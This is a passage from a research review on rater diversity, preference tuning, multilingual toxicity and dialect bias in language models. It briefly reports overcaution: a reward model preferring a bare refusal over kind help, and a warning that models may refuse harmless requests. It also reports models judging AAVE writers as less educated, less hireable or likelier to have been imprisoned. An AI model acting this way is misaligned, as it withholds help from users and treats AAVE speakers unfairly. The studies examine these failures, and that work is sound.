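Saakyan and colleagues then divided the map into quadrants by whether a country's values are more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasise security or self-expression. They counted items that raters from exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. In most datasets, these made up 11 to 14% of the items. For example, one commenter called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asked how many decades it would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expressive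 quadrant found the comment harmful, but all five from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant did.

A team that recruited only from the first quadrant would label this comment safe. But the count probably includes some items flagged by chance, because the method requires only three raters per quadrant. If two quadrants had three raters each, and every rater had the same 20% chance of calling an item unsafe, the method would still flag that item as culturally sensitive about 11% of the time. Most groups were larger, which makes chance flags rarer. With a stricter threshold, the share of flagged items fell to about 3%.

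The researchers also tested whether language models could replace the missing raters. They had four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, predict each quadrant's verdict. On Davani and colleagues' comments, the only set with ratings from all four quadrants, the models did not consistently do better than a program that always answered "unsafe".

### Real disagreement or careless rating?

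Some disagreement has nothing to do with culture. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for differences that come from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and "signal" for differences that arise because the task depends on people's own beliefs and experience. Researchers should try to remove the noise and keep the signal, but they can't tell them apart from the ratings alone.

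Unclear instructions are the easier cause of disagreement to test. Davani and colleagues gave half their participants a definition of extremely offensive language and let the others use their own. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among participants given the definition but did not disappear, so different definitions of "offensive" explain only part of the disagreement.

Researchers can catch inattentive raters by including questions with known answers, as Davani and colleagues did, or by measuring how long people take. In DICES, the typical rater spent two minutes on a conversation, so someone who regularly finished in under 30 seconds was probably not reading it. Asking raters to write down their reasons also helps, because someone who explains that the chatbot agreed with a racist claim has clearly read the exchange, whether or not others agree with the rating.

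Removing people because they disagree with everyone else is riskier. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters that score raters by their pattern of answers. They used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the careless raters (19 of 123 in DICES and 40 of 207 in a survey of crowd workers). Once a filter removed more than about 5% of raters, the average ratings moved away from those of the conscientious raters, because the filter was discarding people with unusual opinions.

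Most careless raters gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, whereas many filters are designed to catch random answers. Just over 60% of the DICES ratings were "safe", so a rater who clicks "safe" every time will agree with the others more often than a thoughtful dissenter does. But the finding that careless raters repeated one answer is partly a result of the method, because Aroyo and colleagues had treated identical answers as one sign of careless work.

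Another approach is to look for disagreement that follows group lines. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that estimates a separate answer for each group, along with each rater's chance of answering carelessly. If minority raters repeatedly give the same unusual answer to an item, the model treats it as their group's view, whereas it treats an answer that only one of them gives as a likely mistake.

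The test of NUTMEG used 500 simulated items, with five ratings each, and 150 simulated raters, 80% of them from a majority group. Standard methods produce one answer per item, so they lost the minority's view more often as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's view with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard method.

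The simulation assumed, as NUTMEG does, that each group has a single true answer, but real groups are less uniform. More than a third of the White raters found the lynching-tree reply unsafe, and members of the communities that slurs target often disagreed about whether a given use was derogatory. NUTMEG would tend to treat this disagreement within groups as error.

### Predicting one person's judgement

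Critics of demographic recruiting say that a label such as "Black woman" or "Indian" poorly predicts what an individual will find harmful. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this in *PLURIHARMS*. They asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They chose many borderline requests, such as a question about the academic literature on self-harm.

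The participants also reported their demographic traits and took tests of values, moral concerns and empathy. Together, these measures explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Ethnicity, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own.

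A person's earlier ratings were much more useful. Given someone's ratings of 100 of the requests, GPT-4.1 predicted their ratings of the other 50 with an average error of 19.6 points. With the group's average ratings instead, the error was 25.4 points, only slightly better than the 26.3 with no ratings. But few users will rate 100 requests for a chatbot, and an error of almost 20 points is still large.

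All the participants lived in the United States and rated requests in English, so the study cannot show how much nationality or language matters. They also judged what users ask rather than what chatbots reply. A request for a wedding joke may be harmless everywhere, even if the joke itself offends some families.

The objection is right that background is a weak guide to an individual's rating, but it can still change a group's verdict. Someone who guessed each rater's view of the lynching-tree reply from race alone would be wrong about 16 of the 48 Black and White raters. Yet most of the Black raters called the reply unsafe and most of the White raters did not, so the majority verdict depends on whom the developer recruits. Preference tuning has the same weakness, as the dinner invitation example showed.

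The mix of raters matters most when opinion is close to evenly split. If 95% of one group and 85% of another reject an insult, a majority of any mix of the two will reject it. If the figures are 55% and 45%, the majority verdict depends on which group has more raters. Culture can therefore explain only a few per cent of the differences between raters and still determine the verdict on a larger share of borderline items.

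When groups disagree about what is offensive, a developer still has to decide whose judgement to follow. Saakyan and colleagues warn against always siding with the group that calls something unsafe, because a chatbot trained that way could refuse too many harmless requests. They suggest adjusting the model for the place where people will use it. That would help with the comment about the Catholic Church if most local users shared a view, but not when people in the same place disagree.

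## Does a more diverse group of raters make models less offensive?

Ratings from different groups of people produce slightly different models. It is still uncertain whether a mixed group of raters produces a less offensive model than a uniform group, because the main experiment compared single groups with each other. How developers combine conflicting ratings and which replies they show to raters seem to matter at least as much as who the raters are.

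### Training on one group's ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies from a chatbot with no safety filtering. All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?" To vary the replies, the researchers instructed the chatbot to answer, for example, as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant scored five replies for toxicity, gender stereotypes, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies.

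Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Black participants' odds of giving a higher emotional awareness rating were 44% higher than White participants', and conservatives' were 27% higher than liberals'. Participants living in Germany and those living in the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five ratings, so the study offers little evidence about national culture.

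The researchers then used DPO to tune seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on ratings from one group at a time. Both groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' replies, and the table gives the average differences as points out of 100.

| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower with women's ratings |
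| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher with White raters' ratings |

The choice of raters therefore affects the model. But these results do not show that White raters gave better feedback than Black raters. Black raters rated more of the original replies as emotionally aware, so a model trained on their ratings may have learned to write replies that they would consider emotionally aware but GPT-4o-mini would not rate that way. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini on about 85% of a sample of 50 replies, but they also applied a single standard. It would be fairer to ask each group which of the two models it preferred.

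The ethnic comparison also includes few people. The study had 138 Black participants, who each rated five replies, so each side of the comparison had at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Members of the same group often disagreed too. Their agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

Ali and colleagues did not compare a mixed panel with a uniform panel of the same size. If the effects of women's and men's ratings average out, GPT-4o-mini would score a model trained on ratings from equal numbers of women and men as slightly more toxic than one trained on women's ratings alone. A developer who wanted only the lowest toxicity score would then recruit the strictest raters, who might all come from one group. The case for a mixed panel is that different people notice different offences, and a single toxicity score cannot test that.

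*Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (2024) gives more direct evidence that recruiting diverse raters helps. It fine-tuned small models on feedback from annotators of diverse backgrounds, and the models then produced culturally insensitive text much less often. However, the feedback was also about cultural matters, so the improvement may have come as much from the subject of the feedback as from the diversity of the annotators.

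### Combining ratings that conflict

In Ali and colleagues' study, participants disagreed at least slightly about 85% of the replies. The researchers tried five ways of handling these disagreements and trained a separate set of models with each. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the same models before tuning. The number of labels is calculated from the size of the dataset, and the last figure is an estimate based on how often raters disagreed.

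| Treatment of disagreement | Labels available for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Use the most common rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only replies that all raters scored alike | About 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information about safety, and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But keeping every rating also provided about three times as many labels. Requiring full consensus left perhaps a twentieth as many, which could explain its poor result even if disagreement contained no information.

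Averaging and majority voting make a better comparison because both leave one label per reply. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did, so the amount of data is not the whole explanation. Averaging lets a dissenting score affect the label. If two raters score a reply 4 for toxicity and a third scores it 1, the majority label is 4 but the average is 3.

Averaging also avoids a problem with majority voting in small panels. Each reply had about three raters, who chose from a five-point scale. If they chose 1, 3 and 5, there was no majority, and the researchers picked one of the three ratings at random. Such ties were probably common, which would explain why majority voting was barely better than using a single rater. The advantage of averaging may therefore come from steadier labels rather than from including minority views. Researchers could test this with a dataset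 such as DICES, which has enough ratings per conversation for a stable majority.

The rating scale mattered too. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it again had less data, but a finer scale also records how strongly someone objects. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that choices between two replies lose much of this detail, even when a dataset identifies each rater. In the example of the college adviser that stops mentioning grants, a scale would let the few students who need the money report a serious loss. The developer would still have to decide whether to give that loss more weight than many mild preferences.

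These effects are large partly because the seven models had little or no safety training. A commercial chatbot already produces much less crude abuse, and the offence that remains is harder for an automatic judge to assess. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 human judgements for each pair of replies, found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed or the replies were similar in quality. So GPT-4o-mini probably judges insults about women more reliably than a clumsy condolence or an overfamiliar greeting.

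### When raters never see the reply they want

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They wrote their own messages, so they knew what they had meant, whereas InstructGPT's raters often had to guess. In some conversations, the researchers asked them to raise something important to them or something that divided their community. Participants rated up to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so they could choose only from the replies the models gave them. All of them spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

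Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether models could learn different values from data like this. They first surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose one of four replies to each. Two replies leaned toward opposite values, a third was balanced between them, and the fourth was an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3.

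The researchers measured the two dimensions that Saakyan and colleagues used to group countries: traditional versus secular values, and survival values, which emphasise security, versus self-expression. Most people's choices averaged near the middle, but every country had many people towards each end.

The replies of 21 leading models varied much less. In English, almost all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi.

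The 41% figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the models' lowest score on both dimensions. It does not mean that people disliked 59% of the replies. Zhang and colleagues also left out the occasions when participants had chosen the ordinary Llama reply, so the figure doesn't show how many people were content with what chatbots already say.

The lack of variety limits what developers can learn from ratings. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, a religious rater can only pick the least unsuitable, and the developer never learns what that person wanted.

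Developers usually draw the candidate replies independently, so the kinds of reply a model rarely gives are usually missing. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, only 15% of sets of four candidates included a traditional reply and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Making the model choose its words more randomly did not reliably help, because it could express the same outlook in many different words.

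Their solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of reply in a set makes another of that kind less likely. They asked a model to write all four replies at once and told it to "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented reply rose to 53%. The instruction did not name any of these values, so the models could already write such replies but rarely did by default.

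To see whether this affected training, the researchers used PRISM's opening prompts to try to move two Llama models towards each of the four values. They compared three sets of candidate replies: independent samples from one model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. They trained the models with DPO and three other methods, including supervised fine-tuning and a form of reinforcement learning.

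With either set of independent replies, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. With negatively correlated replies, they won about 70 to 90% of the time. Asking one model for varied replies was therefore more useful than sampling 21 models independently.

An AI judge based on GPT-4o, rather than human raters, chose the reply closer to the target value and later graded the tuned models by the same standard. It was right on 86% of hand-labelled examples for traditional and secular values and 78% for survival and self-expression. PRISM's original replies differed so little in these values that even a judge that always favoured the same one could not teach it to a model. The failure on those replies is therefore not evidence that PRISM's participants gave poor feedback or outvoted one another.

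Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and raters explained their choice in 44% of them all. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, which makes the dataset better suited than PRISM to studying disagreement about the same reply. The published experiments do not test whether a model trained on the dataset offends fewer people.

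These results apply most directly to norm errors. A model that refuses the Tamil hostess's meal too bluntly can probably write a gentler refusal, and asking it for several styles of politeness would give raters that option. The same approach might help with some inference errors. A developer could ask for replies based on different interpretations of "I'll try", so that at least one treats it as a refusal.

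Varied candidates may not fix a gap in knowledge, because four different guesses about the Korean word "gapbunssa" may all be wrong. Disagreement about values should also be treated differently from disagreement about meaning. A religious and a secular condolence can each suit somebody, but the woman who said "I'll try" meant one thing. Varied candidates can help a rater find the right interpretation, but the finished model should not give a wrong one equal weight.

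### Less toxic text in 17 languages from English data

Developers may not need raters from every community to reduce crude abuse. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained multilingual models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless English texts. They then gave the models provocative openings in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

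| Model | Before training | After training on English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2% of their parameters. Training also made the text somewhat less fluent and, in the larger models, less varied.

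Li and colleagues examined mGPT's internals to explain why English data worked in other languages. They found that 36 of its almost 197,000 small units were active before toxic text and made related toxic words more likely in several languages at once. Directly suppressing these units reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English text had a similar effect because it made the units less active in the other languages too.

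Toxicity fell most in languages where mGPT represented a sentence and its English translation in similar ways. The correlation between this similarity and the reduction in toxicity was 0.73. Spanish, Dutch and other European languages related to English improved most, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least. mGPT also had the least training text in those four languages.

Perspective API scored all the continuations, so the results cover only the 17 languages it supports and the kinds of abuse it can detect. The same service gave high scores to friendly uses of a slur among Black people. Some of the openings were written to provoke culturally specific abuse, but the researchers did not analyse how much of it the training removed. A model could stop producing obscenities in Korean and still answer a grandmother too informally.

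Later work has found less reliable transfer between languages. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on one language helped others more when they had similar scripts and made up more of the pretraining text. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared how models internally represent harmful requests. Within a language, the representations of literal translations and culturally adapted versions were similar, but both were only weakly related to the patterns associated with safety in English. That evidence is correlational, but it fits the weak results for Hindi and Korean.

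Part of the conflict arises because the studies test different tasks. Li and colleagues measured whether a model continued a text abusively, while many other studies measure whether it refuses a dangerous request. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) notes that a model may refuse a request in English but answer it after translation. That project generates training data for 60 languages, with harmful and harmless versions of the same request. The harmless versions help show whether a model has learned to recognise the harm or merely to refuse anything on the subject.

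Removing toxicity can also cause offence. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that current methods can suppress dialect, mixed-language speech and legitimate talk about identity. A model trained to avoid every word that a classifier flags would treat a reclaimed slur as an attack. Raters from the community that reclaimed the slur could object, but English pairs of abusive and harmless text would not teach the model to tell the two uses apart.

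### Harms that depend on local knowledge

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) separated harms that people recognise almost everywhere from harms that take local knowledge to recognise. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful prompts and label them "global" or "local". For example, a question about how to kill oneself by eating detergent is global, while "Why shouldn't the Badjao be educated?" is local because a reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous people in the Philippines whom the education system has left out.

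The researchers tested Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, in six of the languages. They used another model to expand 100 of the prompts in each language into a larger training set. They trained some versions of Aya 23 on global prompts only, some on local prompts only, and some on both. The table shows the share of harmful replies after fine-tuning and DPO. The figures for the original model were calculated from the published reductions.

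| Prompts used in safety training | Harmful replies to local prompts | Harmful replies to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | About 26% | About 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Global and local | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global prompts removed more than half of the local harm, so a model can apply some general lessons to local cases. Training on local prompts reduced both local and global harm even more. Aakanksha and colleagues do not establish why, and the advantage of local prompts over the mixed training set may not be reliable. When they used supervised fine-tuning without DPO, the three training sets gave almost the same results on local prompts, between 10.5% and 11.4%.

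The averages also hide differences between languages. With the mixed training set, harmful replies fell by 79% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi, but by only 32% in French, where harmful replies to local prompts increased. The researchers could not explain this, and it is a reason to check each language separately.

GPT-4 judged the replies for the table, and it missed much of the harm that people found. In a sample of replies, native speakers called 56.7% of the original model's replies harmful, while GPT-4 called 30.8% harmful. After fine-tuning and DPO, native speakers called 30.5% harmful and GPT-4 called 14.4% harmful. Training cut harmful replies by almost half even by the native speakers' judgments, but about twice as many remained as GPT-4 reported.

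GPT-4 had also chosen the better reply in each training pair. The native speakers contributed the prompts and some of the final checks, but their preferences did not train the model. The experiment supports bringing in local people to write the test cases, but it does not show how much more the model would have improved if they had rated the replies. Since GPT-4 missed so many harmful replies in the evaluation, it probably chose some in training that native speakers would have rejected.

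Developers cannot replace local writers with a translation program. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, cites evidence that when a harm depends on several parts of a message, translation often changes its meaning, so safety systems miss it. A translated set of English insults would also contain none about the Badjao.

### Adapting to a group or a person

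As the dinner invitation example showed, a single model trained on pooled ratings will disappoint some group, however varied the raters are. Developers can instead allow for disagreement during training or adapt the model's replies to the person using it. *MixDPO* (2026) takes the first approach, with a version of DPO for preferences that differ in strength.

In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach on toxicity. They compared seven methods that adjust a model's replies to one user's tolerance without retraining the model. Some add to or rewrite the user's prompt, some influence the model's word choice as it writes, and some generate several replies and pick one.

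The researchers estimated each person's sensitivity from that person's PRISM ratings. Perspective API scored every reply the person had rated in six categories, including insults, profanity and threats. For each category, they then calculated:

sensitivity = sum of (dislike × toxicity) / sum of dislike

Dislike is 1 minus the person's rating divided by 100. A reply that someone hated therefore counts for much more than one they liked.

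They tested the methods on Llama-3.1-8B with 200 prompts. For each prompt, they measured the gap between the toxicity scores of the model's reply and those of the reply the person had rated highest. All seven methods narrowed this gap, by 28 to 47%.

The most successful method added a safety instruction and examples chosen for the user's most sensitive category. But much of its improvement came from making replies milder for everyone, and it was among the worst at targeting what each user disliked. It also scored lowest on a test of general knowledge. Methods that adjusted the model's internal activity or chose among finished replies were better targeted but narrowed the gap by only about 29 to 35%. Results varied between demographic groups, and in one case the adjustment made the match worse.

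The sensitivity score also has a weakness, because it depends on which replies a person happened to see. Suppose one person sees replies with toxicity scores of 0.4 and 0 and rates both 50. The formula gives a sensitivity of 0.2, although this person showed no preference for the polite reply. Another person sees replies with toxicity scores of 0.1 and 0, rates the first 0 and the second 100, and gets a sensitivity of only 0.1, despite objecting much more strongly to a milder reply. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles are only a proxy for what people find harmful.

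A personal threshold could help with some norm errors, such as swearing in replies to a user who dislikes it. It would not help a model recognise that "let him cook" is mockery, or that a driver who refuses payment expects the passenger to insist. It also works only when only the user sees the output, and Grok's swearing in Hindi was public.

A more serious objection is that a model adapted to a person or group may adopt their prejudices. Diaconescu and colleagues count a closer match to the user's favourite reply as an improvement, even when that reply is more toxic. If a user gave the highest rating to an insult about women, matching its toxicity would count as an improvement. Zhang and colleagues say they do not advocate releasing models tuned solely to any one of their four sets of values.

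Group ratings carry the same risk. If a developer tuned a chatbot for the Philippines on the average judgement of Filipino raters, the panel might include no Badjao. Its members could share the prejudice in the question about schooling, and their ratings would reinforce it. A panel can include many nationalities and still leave out the people a local insult targets. Even in *CARE*, Guo and colleagues' study of native speakers' ratings, most annotators were international students, who are unlikely to represent every class or minority at home.

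The objection is strongest when a reply concerns people outside the conversation. Declining a meal mainly concerns the guest and the hostess, so a model can follow their customs without wronging anyone else. But the user's community should not decide by majority preference whether Badjao children deserve an education. A developer could therefore adapt etiquette to local raters and keep a common rule against demeaning others.

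That division is hard to apply when etiquette assigns unequal roles. GPT-4o's reason for insisting on paying for dinner was that men customarily pay. Some Iranian raters might approve of that reason, while others would call it sexist.

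## Does human feedback help speakers of non-standard dialects?

Chatbots trained on human feedback describe Black Americans favorably, but they still show bias against people who write in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). In early 2026, leading models rated AAVE writers as less educated and less employable than people who wrote the same thing in standard American English. Models also solve fewer problems when the question is in AAVE.

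AAVE is the best-studied test of whether feedback corrects what a model learned in pretraining, because researchers have thousands of AAVE sentences paired with standard English versions. The sentences in each pair mean the same thing, so a model that treats them differently is responding to the dialect.

### Judging a speaker by the dialect

In a matched-guise test, linguists play people the same message in two dialects and ask what each speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this test for language models. They gave a model a sentence such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and asked what the speaker tends to be like. Then they repeated the question with "I am so happy" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy":

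association with AAVE = average of log(probability of the word after AAVE text / probability after standard text)

A positive result means the word is more likely after AAVE than after Standard English. The study tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, without mentioning race. It used 2,019 AAVE tweets with Standard English translations, plus unpaired tweets in each dialect.

The five traits that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with AAVE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The answers were much more favourable when Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans by name. Asked this way, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only favourable traits, such as "brilliant", although the traits they linked with AAVE were all unfavourable. Hofmann and colleagues call the stereotypes about African Americans by name overt and those linked with the dialect covert.

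Since 1933, psychologists have asked Americans to choose adjectives that describe ethnic groups. The models' covert stereotypes were more negative than the answers in any of these surveys, and most similar to the answers from the 1930s. But the psychologists asked about African Americans by name, which encourages socially acceptable answers. People who hear AAVE without being told the speaker's race also attach racial stereotypes to it, so listeners today might show more negative stereotypes in a matched-guise test than in a survey.

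The dialect also affected decisions. Models tended to match AAVE speakers with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English speakers with jobs that need a degree, such as professor and economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was an unrelated remark by the defendant, models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases for AAVE and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for AAVE and 22.8% for standard English. The trials are unrealistic, but they isolate the effect of dialect.

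Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the models responded this way to any unusual text. Neither Appalachian English nor text with random errors produced the same pattern, and the stereotypes were stronger for texts with more features of AAVE. Larger models predicted AAVE text better but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers.

### What human feedback changed

To see the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. The table shows how favourable each model's five strongest traits were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

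| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of AAVE, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is large, while the change in the second is no bigger than chance would produce. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because raters can recognise and reject an insult about Black people, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike. A rater who sees one reply to one AAVE message can't tell that a speaker of standard English would have received a better reply.

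GPT-3.5 also differs from GPT-3 in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ratings. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test by doing the training themselves. They tuned copies of Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, using DPO, ORPO (a related method) and a form of reinforcement learning. They ran the matched-guise test before and after tuning.

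None of the methods changed Llama 3's covert stereotypes much. The model linked AAVE with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones, which differs from the pattern Hofmann and colleagues found. DPO also had little effect on the covert stereotypes of a second model, Mistral. When the tweets were not matched in meaning, almost every model in the study linked AAVE with less prestigious jobs.

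Barnhart and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 translate 74,806 of the preference examples into AAVE and trained on the translations. The associations moved slightly towards AAVE, but this happened for good and bad traits alike, so the stereotypes remained. This would be expected if both replies in each pair were in AAVE, because choosing between them teaches the model which reply is better, but not whether AAVE speakers are as clever as other people.

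The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, and for much less time than developers do. Meta's chat version of Llama 3, which had far more training of this kind, came closer to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike, but it linked nearly all of them more strongly with standard English. So extensive tuning can change the associations without making them equal.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

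*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the most extensive recent test, covering 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg wrote 15 short personal introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages, then made AAVE versions by applying nine features of the dialect, such as "ain't" and the habitual "be". The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text or its author. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in AAVE.

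| Question | Average change, percentage points | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the message toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The top row is the least clear evidence of prejudice, because a model might be reporting how most American employers see AAVE. Rating someone as less intelligent is harder to excuse when the content is identical. Llama 4 Maverick judged that the writer had probably been in prison 22% of the time for the AAVE introductions and never for the standard versions.

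In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically White names, by an average of 3 points. The same models rated AAVE writers 31 points less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check, since anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" and compare the answers. The study did not test models before and after tuning, so this remains a guess, but it fits the change from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5.

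The size of the dialect gap may partly depend on the method. Each model judged ten texts at a time, usually a mixture of the two dialects, and seeing them together can make the bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The models favoured standard English when they saw one tweet at a time, and generally favoured it more when they saw both. DeepSeek-V3's gaps between the dialects grew by 52% on average. Some other versions of Llama did not show this increase. Asking a chatbot to rank job applicants also involves side-by-side comparison.

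Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling a model which tweet was in AAVE often increased the bias in side-by-side ratings. They present this as a conflict with Hofmann and colleagues, whose models gave more favorable answers when the question mentioned race. But Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans without showing any AAVE text, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and showed an example. A model may have learned to describe African Americans favorably but still rate their speech poorly, even when told that it is AAVE.

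Training aimed directly at the problem had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give each AAVE tweet the score it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two versions' scores shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. When it saw both tweets together, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The training had used single ratings, and any gain in fairness did not carry over to rating the tweets together.

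### How reward models handle AAVE

Reward models steer a chatbot's training, so they could pass on a bias against AAVE or help to correct one. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models. They took RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse reply, and removed the programming questions, leaving 1,843 items. They then used two sets of rules, one for grammar and one for spelling that reflects pronunciation, to make an AAVE version of every prompt and reply.

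AAVE speakers had checked the translation rules in earlier projects. They accepted the output of each grammar rule at least 91% of the time. For texts changed by the spelling rules, they gave 4.69 out of 5 for how well the meaning was preserved, but only 3.01 for how natural the text sounded.

The reward models picked the better reply about 78% of the time on average with the original items and about 74% with the AAVE versions. All 17 models did worse on the AAVE versions, and for 12 of them the drop was larger than chance would explain.

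Some of the new mistakes mattered. Given a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly preferred the refusal. For the AAVE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred the reply that gave a number. Another reward model favoured a kind, practical answer to someone asking where to have a sick dog put down, but for the AAVE version it favoured a bare refusal to help. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to respond worse to people who write in AAVE.

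Mire and colleagues also checked which dialect the reward models favoured in a chatbot's replies. When the prompt was in AAVE, all 17 models scored replies in standard English higher than the same replies in AAVE, by an average of 0.57 standard deviations. When the prompt was in standard English, the gap was 0.62, so the user's dialect made almost no difference. Training with these models would push a chatbot towards standard English whichever dialect the user wrote in. That fits the behaviour of GPT-3.5, which mostly answered in standard American English when Fleisig and colleagues wrote to it in other varieties.

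However, the AAVE replies were chatbot prose that a program had altered, and a reward model may have given them lower scores because they sounded odd. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, the results were mixed. Six reward models preferred the standard version, nine preferred the AAVE version, and two had no clear preference. These texts were mostly tweets, which are nothing like the replies that reward models normally score, so neither result settles whether the models penalize authentic AAVE.

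### The dialect tax

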